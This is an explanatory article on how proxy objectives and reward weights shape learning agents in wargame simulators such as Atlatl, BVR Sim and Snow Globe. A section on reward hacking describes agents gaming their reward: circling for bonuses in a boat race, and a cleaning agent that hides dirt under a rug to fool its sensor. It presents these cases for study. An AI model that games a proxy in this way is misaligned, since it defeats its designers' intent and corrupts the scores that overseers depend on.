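# Proxy Objectives in Strategic Wargame Simulations with Learning Agents

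## Wargames, learning agents and proxy objectives

A wargame is a model of conflict in which the players' decisions change what happens next. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, rehearse plans and compare weapons, and researchers have built software that can replace some or all of the players. A software player needs a stated goal, and designers usually pick something a computer can count, such as enemy losses, ground held or points scored. Governments, however, go to war for a political purpose, such as restoring a border or securing a treaty. The countable goal is then a proxy objective, which stands in for the intended objective, the result that the designer or the political authority wants the player to achieve. A program can become very good at pursuing the proxy objective without achieving the intended one.

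Every wargame also needs adjudication, a way of turning moves into outcomes. Adjudication can rely on an umpire's judgement, a table of dice results or a computer model of combat.

### Playing for insight and playing to win

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces modern wargaming to Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reisswitz father and son, wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres. It gives an example of a useful game from 1905, when Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing out a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were in operation by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France lost before help could arrive. Britain reworked its mobilisation and shipping plans as a result.

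The Army discovered a shipping problem through that game, and which player won hardly matters now. *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 papers on AI in wargames by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, calls a wargame "serious" when its main objective is insight and winning is secondary. In chess, winning is the whole point. Players in a serious wargame also try to win, because the sponsor would learn nothing from careless play, but the sponsor studies the record of the game for something other than the final score. A program that plays for the score also tries to win, but it doesn't pursue the sponsor's question unless somebody finds a way to write that question into its goal.

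NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as one in which people make the decisions, so it classes a contest between automated players as computer or simulation-assisted analysis. Matlin and colleagues use the word more widely, for games whose players may be people, software or a mixture, and research on AI players mostly does the same. The narrower definition is still a useful warning about automated play. No two games between humans run alike, and Allied Command Transformation cautions that a wargame by itself does not predict what will happen. Software can play the same scenario thousands of times, which makes the results look more like measurements, but what they measure is how those programs play when they pursue the goals they were given.

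Wargames also differ in level. A tactical game covers a single fight between units, an operational game covers a campaign, and a strategic game covers the conduct of a whole war, sometimes including the decision to start it. For software, the levels differ in the kind of decision the player makes. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, compares two commercial games. In Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations, a player can give orders as often as once a second for two or three hours. In Flashpoint Campaigns, the player enters orders for all units at a few fixed points, then watches the program move them for 15 to 30 minutes of simulated time. A count of destroyed vehicles is a reasonable guide to success in a tank engagement, but a much poorer guide to whether a government should have accepted a ceasefire offer.

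### How software players get their goals

Most software players in rule-bound wargames learn by trial and error, through a method called reinforcement learning. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) describes the standard loop. At each step the agent observes a state, which in a wargame might be the position and strength of every unit on the map. It then takes an action, such as moving a tank company one hexagon north, and the simulation returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in each state. Training repeats this loop many times and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

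The total includes future rewards, usually at a discount. For a policy π, the quantity that training tries to raise is the expected return

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent can therefore learn to sacrifice a unit now for a larger gain in twenty moves' time, but only if the larger gain appears somewhere in the reward.

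The game score, the training reward and the evaluation measure can all be proxies for the same intended objective, but they need not agree. The wargame uses the game score to determine who is ahead. The learning algorithm maximises the training reward, which designers often make different from the game score to speed up learning. Researchers use the evaluation measure to judge the finished agent.

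An agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself or its rivals, so the opposition improves as the agent does. This removes the need for thousands of hours of human play, but it does not correct a bad objective, because the copies learn from rewards that the same designer wrote.

A language-model agent gets its goal differently. It learns from a very large body of general text, and usually nobody trains it in the game. Hogan and Brennen (2024) built a system of this kind, Snow Globe, and describe it in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. On each turn, the software sends the model a record of the game so far, a written description of the character it is to play, and a question asking what it does in response. The model answers in prose. Another call to a language model then acts as umpire and combines the players' plans into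 an account of what happened. Matlin and colleagues expect this approach to suit open-ended games, where players may propose any move they can put into words, whereas reinforcement learning suits games with a fixed set of moves and strict rules for resolving them.

In Snow Globe, the goal is a sentence or two of the character description, and its wording matters. Hogan and Brennen set up a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, over a disputed province. They wrote two versions of each leader. The "dove" was to avoid war at all costs and secure the national interest if possible, while the "hawk" was to secure that interest even by starting a war. They ran each pairing 20 times, and armed conflict broke out in 1 game between two doves, 4 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 between two hawks. Hogan and Brennen advise against putting much weight on the raw frequencies,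 and the result is hardly surprising, but it means that a designer who writes a goal in English has to choose priorities, much as a designer who writes a reward function does. Researchers have also used similar agents in simulated nuclear crises.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that fails to serve the intended objective, or harms it. In the best-known example, an agent playing a boat-racing video game learned to circle endlessly and collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. People do this too, as when some universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings.

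Both examples appear in the introduction to the first formal treatment of the subject, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definition compares two reward functions, a proxy and a true one, across a set of possible policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

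In words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the robot is rewarded only for the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward (attic only) | True reward (all rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

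Moving from the upper row to the lower one improves the proxy and halves the true reward. The same could happen in a military setting if a company has orders to hold a bridge until relief arrives, but its reward counts the enemy vehicles it destroys. Leaving the bridge to chase a retreating column may raise that count, even though it would be a disastrous failure to carry out the orders.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random with chosen probabilities, no designer can find a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never disagrees with it. Over that full set of policies, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often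 the policy leads there. Each reward function is therefore like a flat slope over the space of possible behaviours. If two slopes have different uphill directions, some step climbs one and descends the other, and an agent that can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction can take that step. Restricting attention to policies that already do well on the proxy does not help, because small adjustments in every direction remain possible there too.

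The result changes for a finite list of policies, because the list may contain no policy in the dangerous direction. Skalse and colleagues proved that some imperfect but unhackable proxy exists in this case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on a single line.

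Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. A single pair of misordered policies makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely a learning agent is to encounter them. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

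Whether an agent learns the bad policy depends partly on how easy that policy is to find. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built another cleaning robot with a sensor that cannot tell clean floor from dirt under a rug. Across 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing to the bin, while a policy meant to deliver the dirt scored 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 of the four units. Osei then trained an agent on the sensor reward alone in one layout, and it finished with a sensor score of 23 and no deliveries. Hiding dirt takes one action and delivering it takes a sequence of several, so random exploration finds hiding first. Osei included the loophole deliberately, so the experiment does not show how common such loopholes are.

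Laidlaw and colleagues give a later, more practical definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a reference policy, such as typical human driving in their traffic example, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one. For a wargame, the reference policy might be the plan of a competent human staff. The test would then be whether the trained agent serves the intended objective worse than the staff would have, and applying it requires some way of judging the intended objective.

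### Why military counts are proxies

Discussions of the purpose of war usually start with *On War*, which the Prussian officer Clausewitz wrote in the 1820s. He defines war as an act of violence intended to compel an opponent to do our will. Force is the means and the opponent's submission is the object. He argues that to be sure of submission one must disarm the enemy, so disarmament becomes the immediate aim of the fighting and, in theory, "takes the place of the final object". Disarmament is thus a proxy for submission, and Clausewitz spends much of the opening chapter explaining why the substitution holds only in the abstract.

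His reasons are that real wars grow out of earlier politics, unfold over many separate acts, and rarely end in a final result, since a beaten state may see its defeat as a temporary harm that later politics can repair. Once the logic of overthrowing the enemy weakens, the political object again becomes the standard for setting both the military aim and the amount of effort. Sometimes the political object can itself be the military aim, as when a state goes to war to conquer a province. Otherwise the commander must choose an "equivalent" that can take its place in making peace. He describes war as a continuation of policy by other means, and holds that policy influences the fighting throughout.

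Casualties inflicted and ground taken are equivalents in this sense. They are valuable because of what they might bring about in peace negotiations, and they can lose that value. Clausewitz describes a state that has conquered the province it wanted and so has no further need to act. An agent rewarded for every enemy unit destroyed has no such stopping point.

Enemy losses also measure progress toward a war's political purpose better in some wars than in others. Clausewitz argues that military and political ends are close when the motives are powerful and a people's whole existence is at stake, and that they diverge as the motives weaken. If he is right, enemy losses are a tolerable proxy in a war of national survival and a bad one in a limited dispute over fishing rights. But he also calls it an absurdity to build a principle of moderation into the philosophy of war, so a reward that simply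 penalised violence would be no closer to his idea of a political object than one that counted kills.

### The case for counting anyway

Designers still need a numerical score because reinforcement learning cannot run without one, and no simulator can calculate an alliance's credibility from a map of hexagons. A crude score may also be enough for the research question. Black and Darken use Atlatl, a deliberately simple combat simulator that scores kills, losses and the holding of urban areas, and they note that users can easily change these measures. They want to find out which learning methods cope with large scenarios, so the score must be difficult to maximise and the same for every method. It matters little whether the score reflects what a government would go to war for.

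For some military questions, the measured objective is also close to the intended one. Goodman and colleagues sort defence wargames into four kinds by purpose. The largest games test a whole planned force, involve tens or hundreds of participants, and cover diplomacy, logistics and the aftermath of the fighting. Procurement games, the most constrained kind, inform a choice between a few pieces of equipment by running tightly controlled scenarios many times. If the question is which of two anti-tank missiles stops more tanks in a given valley, the number of tanks stopped is close to the intended objective.

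The cleaning robot offers some formal support for this view. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more than either of the other rooms. So leaving things out can be harmless. The attic-only reward failed even though the robot had only eight possible policies, so having few options does not guarantee that a proxy is unhackable.

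The defence is weakest when the agent is meant to find new strategies. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) proposes using reinforcement-learning players in wargames either to reproduce the strategies of a realistic adversary or to generate new, optimised ones. A designer who asks for new strategies cannot check the reward in advance against policies that nobody has thought of yet. Goodman and colleagues warn that a badly balanced scale of victory points can lead to implausible play and discourage an agent from exploring beyond the strategies its designers already had in mind.

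## How a simulated contest is specified

Besides an agent's goal, the designer of a simulated war must specify a map, two forces, what each side can see, which moves are legal, how combat is resolved and when play stops. Changing any of these can alter which behaviour scores best, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

Atlatl, the combat simulator from the US Naval Postgraduate School, is simple enough to describe part by part. Two sides, blue and red, take turns moving units across a map of hexagons, where they fight each other and occupy cities. The table lists the parts of such a contest, who usually decides each one, and what Atlatl leaves out.

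| Part | Who usually sets it | What Atlatl leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario and forces | Sponsor or researcher | The cause of the war, allies, civilians |
| Observation | Researcher | Hidden enemy units |
| Legal actions | Simulator's developer; the researcher may narrow the list | Negotiation and surrender |
| Adjudication | Simulator's developer | Luck, morale, supply |
| End conditions | Researcher | Ceasefires and settlements |
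| Game score | Developer or researcher | Everything except damage and control of cities |
| Training reward | Researcher | Falls in the score, which count as zero |
| Evaluation measure | Researcher | How the agent earned its points |

The sponsor presumably knows the purpose of the simulated war, but often has little say over anything below the first row. Researchers also inherit much of the specification. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the US Army Research Laboratory's search for a simulator that could train an artificial commander. It had to run faster than real time, take orders from a learning program, run many copies at once, vary its starting conditions and represent combat realistically. The researchers found none that did all of this, so they adapted StarCraft II, a commercial game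 whose combat rules were written for entertainment, and built a brigade-sized scenario in it called TigerClaw.

### Forces, information and moves

The most recent Atlatl experiments, reported in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025), use randomly generated boards of 10 by 10 hexagons with six or nine units on each side and one or two cities. If one side has fewer units, the cities go on that side's half of the board. If the forces are equal, they go on the middle line. This rule seems intended to keep games fair, but it also restricts what an agent can learn, because an agent trained on these boards never starts a game against a stronger enemy whose half contains a city.

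The agent sees the board as a stack of grids, each carrying one kind of information, such as the strength of every red unit, the terrain, the owner of each city or the current score. Nothing is hidden from the agent, so it has no reason to scout or deceive, unlike a real commander, who spends much of a battle trying to locate the enemy.

The form of the observation can matter as much as its content. In *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, Black and Darken (2024) trained two kinds of agent with the same reward, the same opponent and the same 10 million training steps. One kind saw the whole board in full detail, and the other saw a small area centred on the unit about to move, with everything farther away compressed into a ring of summary values. On 5-by-5 boards, the agent with the compressed view averaged 225.3 points over 100,000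 games and the agent with the full view averaged −488.6. A simple scripted player averaged 124.3. The objective cannot explain the gap between the two agents, because it was the same for both. On 12-by-12 boards, both agents lost heavily, while the scripted player still averaged 128.7.

A single infantry unit has seven possible actions. It can pass, or it can move into any of the six neighbouring hexagons, attacking if an enemy is there. No sequence of these actions can express an offer of peace terms, so whatever its reward, an agent cannot learn that negotiating would have led to fewer losses than fighting.

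Researchers sometimes narrow the list further to make learning easier. In the 2025 experiments, the learning agent is a "manager" that sends three units to one of 49 areas of the map. Scripts then control the units' movement and fighting. A unit attacks any enemy that comes within range before it moves on, so the manager can't order its units to pass an enemy without fighting. Even if its reward placed a very high value on avoiding casualties, the manager could avoid fights only by steering its units along routes where they would meet no enemies.

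### Combat and the end of the game

Cannon and Goericke (2021), in *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, set out Atlatl's combat rule. It comes from a family of formulas named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which a force causes losses in proportion to its own strength:

damage = attacker's strength × firepower × terrain factor × 0.5.

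Firepower depends on the types of the attacking and target units, and infantry in a city or on rough ground takes half the usual damage. The same attack always has the same result. Every unit starts with 100 strength points, and the simulation removes it once its strength drops below 50.

Removing a unit has a large effect on the score because the other side also receives the points the unit had left. Reducing an enemy unit from 100 to 50 earns 50 points. One more point of damage takes it to 49, removes it, and earns another 50. The scoring therefore rewards finishing off a weakened unit before starting on a fresh one. That may well be sound tactics, but the incentive comes from a threshold in the rules, and changing the threshold would change which shots are rewarded.

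A game ends when one side has no units left or when it reaches its phase limit. In each phase, one side can act with all its units, and two phases make a full turn. Black and Darken set the limit at 40 phases in the 2025 experiments so that a unit could cross the board and come back.

A time limit also determines which side has to take risks. Cannon and Goericke describe a scenario that Moy and Shekh used to train an agent in Coral Sea, an Australian Defence Force wargame. A blue unit had to reach the starting position of a red unit within a fixed number of rounds. If neither side did anything, red won. This rule suits a garrison that expects relief on a known date. If the attacker could simply wait outside for another month, a defender trained under the same time limit would learn to rely on a rescue that isn't coming in the real situation.

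### Atlatl's score

Atlatl counts the score from blue's point of view:

S_total = S_blue city + S_blue combat − (S_red city + S_red combat).

The city terms are points for controlling cities, and the combat terms are points for damage to the other side. Blue gains one point for every strength point that red loses, and loses one for every strength point of its own. With a single city on the map, the side in control receives 24 points per phase. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), Black's doctoral dissertation, gives the general rule of 24 divided by the number of cities, so two cities are worth 12 points each. If w is the value of one city for one phase, the whole score comes to

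S_total = w × (blue's phases of control − red's phases of control) + (red's losses − blue's losses).

Each city starts neutral. A side takes control of a city by moving a unit into it and keeps control, even after the unit leaves, until an enemy unit moves in. Phases of control are added up over all cities, and losses include any points a unit has left when it is removed.

Black and Darken describe holding urban areas as a surrogate for all kinds of operations in which troops seize and hold ground. It counts heavily in the score. If a side could hold the only city for all 40 phases, it would collect 960 points, compared with 900 for destroying an enemy force of nine units. Holding the city for 25 phases is worth as much as destroying a force of six units.

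The school's researchers have changed these weights over time. When Cannon and Goericke wrote their thesis in 2021, blue's score fell by two for each strength point blue lost and rose by one for each strength point red lost. They said the doubled penalty represented the superiority of the defence. In one of their small scenarios, two blue units attack one red unit that stays in place and shoots back. With perfect play, blue loses 50 strength points and destroys the red unit, for a score of 100 − 2 × 50 = 0. The same moves would score 50 under the later weights.

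This choice put a belief about combat into the score, although the simulator's combat formula could have represented it by giving the defender higher firepower, which would inflict more damage. Doubling the penalty leaves the damage unchanged and expresses a value judgment, that blue's soldiers count for twice as much as red's. Either change would make an agent trained to maximise the score more cautious, but readers of the results should know which one caused the caution.

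### Trading ground for losses

An invented example shows how much depends on w. Suppose blue can choose between two policies on a map with one neutral city, which red never reaches. Policy A takes the city, holds it for 5 phases, inflicts losses of 60 strength points and suffers losses of 150. Policy B avoids the city, inflicts losses of 40 and suffers losses of 20. Each strength point is worth one point of score.

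Policy A scores 5w + 60 − 150 = 5w − 90. Policy B scores 40 − 20 = 20 for any w. The scores are equal when 5w − 90 = 20, which gives w = 22.

| Points per phase for the city (w) | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 | B |
| 22 | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| 24 | 30 | 20 | A |

The battlefield events are the same in every row. Yet a designer who set the weight at 20 would report that the best strategy is to avoid the city, while one who set it at 24 would recommend taking it, despite losing 130 more strength points. Each recommendation would reflect the designer's choice of weight as much as the tactics.

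Choosing the weights means judging how many casualties a piece of ground is worth. At w = 24, the designer treats holding the city for one phase as worth the loss of nearly a quarter of a fresh unit, even if they chose the number for convenience or copied it from an earlier study. Leaving cities out of the score is also a judgement, because it sets their worth at zero.

Atlatl's own rule can also reverse the ranking without anyone making a decision about values. If a second city is added in a far corner that neither side visits, each city is worth 12 points per phase, policy A's score falls to −30, and policy B wins comfortably. Dividing by the number of cities is a reasonable way to keep the total value of ground steady from map to map, but it also halves the first city's value relative to soldiers, even though nothing happens at the second city.

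### The clock and the discount

At any fixed weight, a longer game also favours holding ground over preserving lives, because city points accumulate for as long as the game lasts, while each unit can be destroyed only once. At w = 20, policy B beats policy A by 10 points. If the game ran one phase longer and A kept the city without further fighting, A would score 30 and overtake B.

A fixed end also means that nothing after it counts toward the score. A city that the enemy would retake in phase 41 earns as much in phase 40 as one that is safe. A unit can also advance into danger on the last turn without suffering the consequences if the enemy doesn't get to reply. Black and Darken give their agents a 25-point bonus when the game ends, which they found discourages units from moving into the enemy's attack range on the last turn. The bonus addresses one effect of the time limit, but others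 could remain, such as failing to keep a reserve for later fighting.

The learning algorithm adds a preference for earlier rewards. Atlatl's score counts a point in phase 3 and a point in phase 38 equally, but the agent's expected return discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which Black and Darken set at 0.93 per step. A reward ten steps away therefore counts for about 48% of its full value, and one forty steps away for about 5%.

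This can overturn the example at w = 24, where the game score prefers policy A. Suppose all the fighting happens at once, the five payments for the city arrive one step apart afterwards, and the agent trains on plain changes in the score. The city is then worth

24 × (0.93 + 0.93² + 0.93³ + 0.93⁴ + 0.93⁵) ≈ 97

points, down from 120. Policy A's return drops to about 7, while policy B's stays at 20. The wargame would declare A the better player, and training would produce B. To make the agent indifferent, the designer would have to raise w to about 27.

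How far ahead the agent looks also depends on what counts as a step. An agent that moves six units one after another makes six decisions in a single phase. If the discount applies at each decision, rewards lose about a third of their value before the first unit moves again. The manager in the 2025 experiments chooses a new area only after all its surviving units have reached the old one, so the same discount factor of 0.93 covers a much longer stretch of the game. The manager averaged 490 points, while agents that controlled single units averaged −603. Black and Darken attribute this mainly to the manager having fewer situations and choices to learn, but looking further ahead may also have helped.

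Many researchers choose the discount to keep learning stable, but it can also change how an agent fights. Goecks and colleagues report that Boron and Darken, in an earlier study of small engagements, could steer their agents towards different principles of war by adjusting it. Cannon and Goericke identify these principles as mass, concentrating force at the decisive point, and economy of force, using as little as possible elsewhere. Military staffs argue about when each principle applies, and in those simulations the discount helped determine which one the agents followed.

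### The opponent

An agent learns to beat the opponent it plays against. Black and Darken's agents face a scripted opponent called Pass-Agg, from "passive" and "aggressive". On each turn, it totals each side's strength. If its own side is at least as strong, its units head for a combination of the nearest enemy and the nearest city. Otherwise, they head for the nearest city. A unit with an enemy in range always attacks, choosing its target at random.

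Testing every agent against a script like this makes results comparable, but the script's behavior has patterns that an agent can learn to exploit. Pass-Agg never holds back to set a trap and never passes up a target. The manager's average of 490 points against it measures skill against an opponent with those patterns, which the agent had 10 million training steps to learn.

Cannon and Goericke's thesis shows how much the opponent's script can change the best possible score. Against the red unit that stays put and shoots back, perfect play by two blue units scores 0. When red is instead scripted to retreat whenever two blue units stand next to it, perfect play scores 100, because blue can drive red back and destroy it without losing any strength. The forces and weights are the same in both cases, so a score of 0 is optimal only against the first script.

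A learning opponent removes the fixed habits, but because both sides change during training, an agent can become good at beating its latest rival and lose the ability to beat an older, simpler one. Cannon and Goericke describe how the developers of AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II at the highest competitive level, dealt with this by regularly matching their strong agents against weaker ones. The result still depends on which rivals the developers keep in the pool.

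### Training reward and evaluation

Researchers who use Atlatl seldom train on the raw score. They use a modified version, the Boron reward, which rewards increases in the score, gives less for them as blue's own force shrinks, and ignores decreases. The Boron reward can rank outcomes differently from the raw score. In one of Cannon and Goericke's scenarios, two blue units fight two red ones, and perfect play ends in one of two ways, depending on which blue unit the surviving red unit happens to shoot.

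| Ending | Strength of the last blue unit | Game score | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoots the damaged unit | 75 | −50 | 150 |
| Red shoots the fresh unit | 50 | −100 | 175 |

The ending with the worse wargame score earns the higher training reward. This does little harm here, because red makes the choice and blue cannot influence it. If blue could influence it, training would push the agent towards the ending with the worse score.

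Black and Darken return to the game score for evaluation and average it over 100,000 games. This is a sensible safeguard, since a rise in the training reward might come entirely from the modifications. However, the average does not show how the agent earned its points. A mean of 490 could come from about 20 phases of city control with equal losses on both sides, or from destroying almost five enemy units without taking a city. Black and Darken say that the manager destroyed more, lost less and held cities for longer, which they could not have determined from the mean alone.

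Evaluation results also depend on which games are used. The 2025 evaluation reused the random seeds from training, so it tested the agents on the kind of situations they had practised. Cannon and Goericke ran a stricter check on five agents that had learned a perfect two-against-one attack from the middle of the map, by moving the same formation to other positions. The agents attacked perfectly from odd-numbered columns but wandered at random from even-numbered ones. All five would have received perfect scores if they had been evaluated only from the original position. The dissertation *Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), also from the Naval Postgraduate School, addresses this problem by generating and varying scenarios to expose weaknesses in AI players.

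### Reward weights as settings

Newer simulators make the weights easier to see and to change. BVR Sim, which Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, released as open-source software, simulates air combat between fighters that engage each other with missiles from beyond visual range. Each aircraft's reward is a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each r on the right measures one thing, such as survival, speed, a height advantage, evading a missile, the outcome of a missile shot or winning the engagement. A text file specifies the weights, the aircraft, their weapons, the starting positions, the opponent's script and the length of the game. A researcher can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero, then rerun the training without changing the program. The simulator can report each term separately, so a researcher can see whether an agent earned its reward by winning or by flying high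 and fast.

This arrangement makes it routine to run the experiment the invented example calls for. A researcher can train agents at several values of w, rather than defend a single one, and publish the value at which the agents' behaviour changes. If the preferred tactic stays the same across a wide range of weights, readers who disagree about what ground or aircraft are worth can still accept it. They need to know if a small change in the weight, such as from 20 to 24, alters the tactic.

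The settings only adjust the balance between existing reward terms. Sun and Tan's list has no term for a neutral airliner or for a government that wants to avoid a wider war. A researcher could add one, but other parts of the simulator might stop it from having any effect. By default, the learning agent chooses a heading, an altitude, a speed and whether to fire, and the simulator picks the target and the weapon. An agent penalized for shooting at the wrong aircraft could therefore hold its fire but not choose a different target. Sun and Tan also list electronic warfare, communications, weather and concealment by terrain as incomplete, so no weight can teach an agent to use them well.

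Settings unrelated to the objective can affect results more than the weights do. Sun and Tan trained an agent to fly only the F-16, then had it fly other fighters against a fixed scripted opponent for 960 games with each type. In the F-22, it won 80% of its games when the simulator used flight-control settings made for that aircraft and none with the F-16's settings.

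## Casualty and force ratios as objectives

Losses are the easiest thing to count in a simulated battle, and they give a learning agent frequent feedback. A combat simulator records damage almost continuously, while a city may change hands only once or twice in a game. Commanders also have good reason to care about losses, because a destroyed battalion cannot fight next week and its soldiers' lives matter in themselves. A reward without a term for the agent's own losses would not directly penalize the agent for losing those soldiers. Designers mainly interested in territory may also include such a term, as the TigerClaw researchers did.

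To train an agent on casualties, a designer has to combine both sides' casualty counts into one number. The formula can determine whether the agent seeks a large battle, picks off patrols or avoids combat.

### Ratios and differences

Let K stand for the enemy's losses and L for the agent's own. The exchange ratio is K/L, and the loss difference is K − L. If blue (the agent's side) starts with strength B₀ and red starts with R₀, the difference in surviving strength is

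(B₀ − L) − (R₀ − K).

Some designers compare the share of each force that survives instead:

(1 − L/B₀) − (1 − K/R₀) = K/R₀ − L/B₀.

Suppose blue has 25 tanks and red has 100. Blue can fight a large battle, ambush a patrol or avoid contact.

| Policy | Red losses | Blue losses | Exchange ratio | Loss difference | Difference in surviving tanks | Difference in surviving shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
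| Large battle | 40 | 20 | 2 | 20 | −55 | −0.40 |
| Ambush | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −73 | −0.01 |
| No fighting | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | −75 | 0 |

The ambush has the best exchange ratio, the large battle has the best loss difference, and avoiding contact leaves the best balance of surviving shares. When the starting forces are fixed, the difference in surviving tanks always gives the same ranking as the loss difference, because the two differ only by the constant B₀ − R₀. Using shares changes the ranking because each of blue's 25 tanks is a larger part of its force than each of red's 100.

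The exchange ratio is also undefined when blue loses nothing, so it cannot distinguish destroying one tank without loss from destroying fifty without loss. A programmer might avoid the error by adding a small number to L, but the choice of number can change which policy the agent learns. With 1 added, the large battle scores 40/21, or about 1.9, and the ambush scores 3/2, or 1.5. With 0.1 added, the large battle scores about 2.0 and the ambush about 2.7.

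Ratios are also hard to use in reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards over many steps. The loss difference can be split into a small reward for each exchange of fire, but the exchange ratio cannot. If blue fights the ambush and then the large battle, its overall ratio is 43/21, or about 2, while the sum of the two separate ratios is 5. A designer who wants to reward the true ratio has to wait until the end of the game, and so gives up the frequent feedback that made losses attractive as an objective.

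The same problem affects evaluation, where one lucky game can make a mediocre agent look strong. If blue destroys ten units and loses one in the first game, then destroys two and loses ten in the second, its average ratio is 5.1, although it has destroyed only 12 units and lost 11 overall.

### Lanchester's law and weak targets

Lanchester's combat equations, the source of Atlatl's damage formula, explain which battles look attractive under each measure. In their best-known form, every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side then loses strength at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

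dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB.

B and R are the two strengths at a given moment, ρ is the rate at which one red unit destroys blue units, and β is the rate at which one blue unit destroys red units. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dB/dR = ρR/(βB), which rearranges to βB dB = ρR dR. Integrating from the start of the battle gives Lanchester's square law:

β(B₀² − B²) = ρ(R₀² − R²).

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, because a larger force both inflicts damage faster and spreads the damage it receives across more units. If the two sides' units are equally effective and blue starts with more of them, blue will have √(B₀² − R₀²) units left after destroying red, where B₀ and R₀ are the initial numbers of blue and red units.

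Suppose blue and red each have 100 units. If they all meet at once, the two sides destroy each other. If blue catches red in two isolated groups of 50, it finishes the first fight with about 87 units and the second with about 71. Blue has then destroyed the same 100 units while losing about 29. An agent trained on casualties can therefore discover the principle of mass from the score alone.

The measures differ in how weak a target they favor. The table shows the results when 100 blue units attack an isolated red force and destroy it completely.

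| Red units | Blue losses | Exchange ratio | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 36.6 |
| 70 | 28.6 | 2.4 | 41.4 |
| 90 | 56.4 | 1.6 | 33.6 |

The exchange ratio rises as the target shrinks. For small targets it is roughly 2B₀/R₀, so halving the size of the target doubles the ratio. The loss difference is highest against a force about 71% as large as blue's. An agent trained on the ratio should therefore seek out very small enemy forces, while one trained on the difference should seek a substantial force that it still outnumbers.

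Both preferences can be sound tactics, but neither depends on why the enemy units are there. If a red detachment of 90 holds the bridge that blue needs and a red patrol of 10 has lost its way in the woods, blue gets a better ratio by chasing the patrol. An opponent could exploit this by leaving small units exposed as bait.

Massing forces is attractive partly because of the combat model. In a narrow pass, only the units at the front can fight, so reinforcements waiting behind them do not increase the rate of fire or improve the exchange ratio. Losses depend on how well the front units fight. An agent that learns to mass its forces in a simulator built on Lanchester's square law has learned a consequence of the equations, and a researcher needs other evidence that the lesson applies to a particular battlefield.

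### How penalties for losses teach avoidance

A designer who wants a cautious agent can count its own losses more heavily than the enemy's:

reward = K − λL.

A fight improves this reward only if K/L is greater than λ, so the penalty sets the exchange ratio above which the agent should accept battle. Atlatl's early scoring doubled the penalty, so blue gained from a fight only if it destroyed more than two enemy strength points for each one it lost. *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames* tests a similar loss aversion in a game about allocating defence resources.

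If no available fight meets the required ratio, the agent's best policy is to avoid fighting. This suits a force whose main task is to survive until reinforcements arrive, but a column sent to relieve a besieged town would stay in camp and take no losses while the town fell.

Penalties can also make an agent avoid fights that are worth having. An untrained agent moves and shoots almost at random, so it loses most of its early battles. It may learn that combat leads to penalties before it learns to fight well. Once it starts avoiding the enemy, it gets little further practice.

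Lee, Oh and Lee (2026), in *TABX*, describe this problem in a fast battle simulator they built for research on teams of learning agents. Each unit has a health value, and the reward at each step is the change in

average health share of allies − average health share of enemies.

A unit's health share is its current health divided by its maximum. The team also receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Lee and colleagues write that the penalty for losing often makes agents "avoid combat to minimize potential losses".

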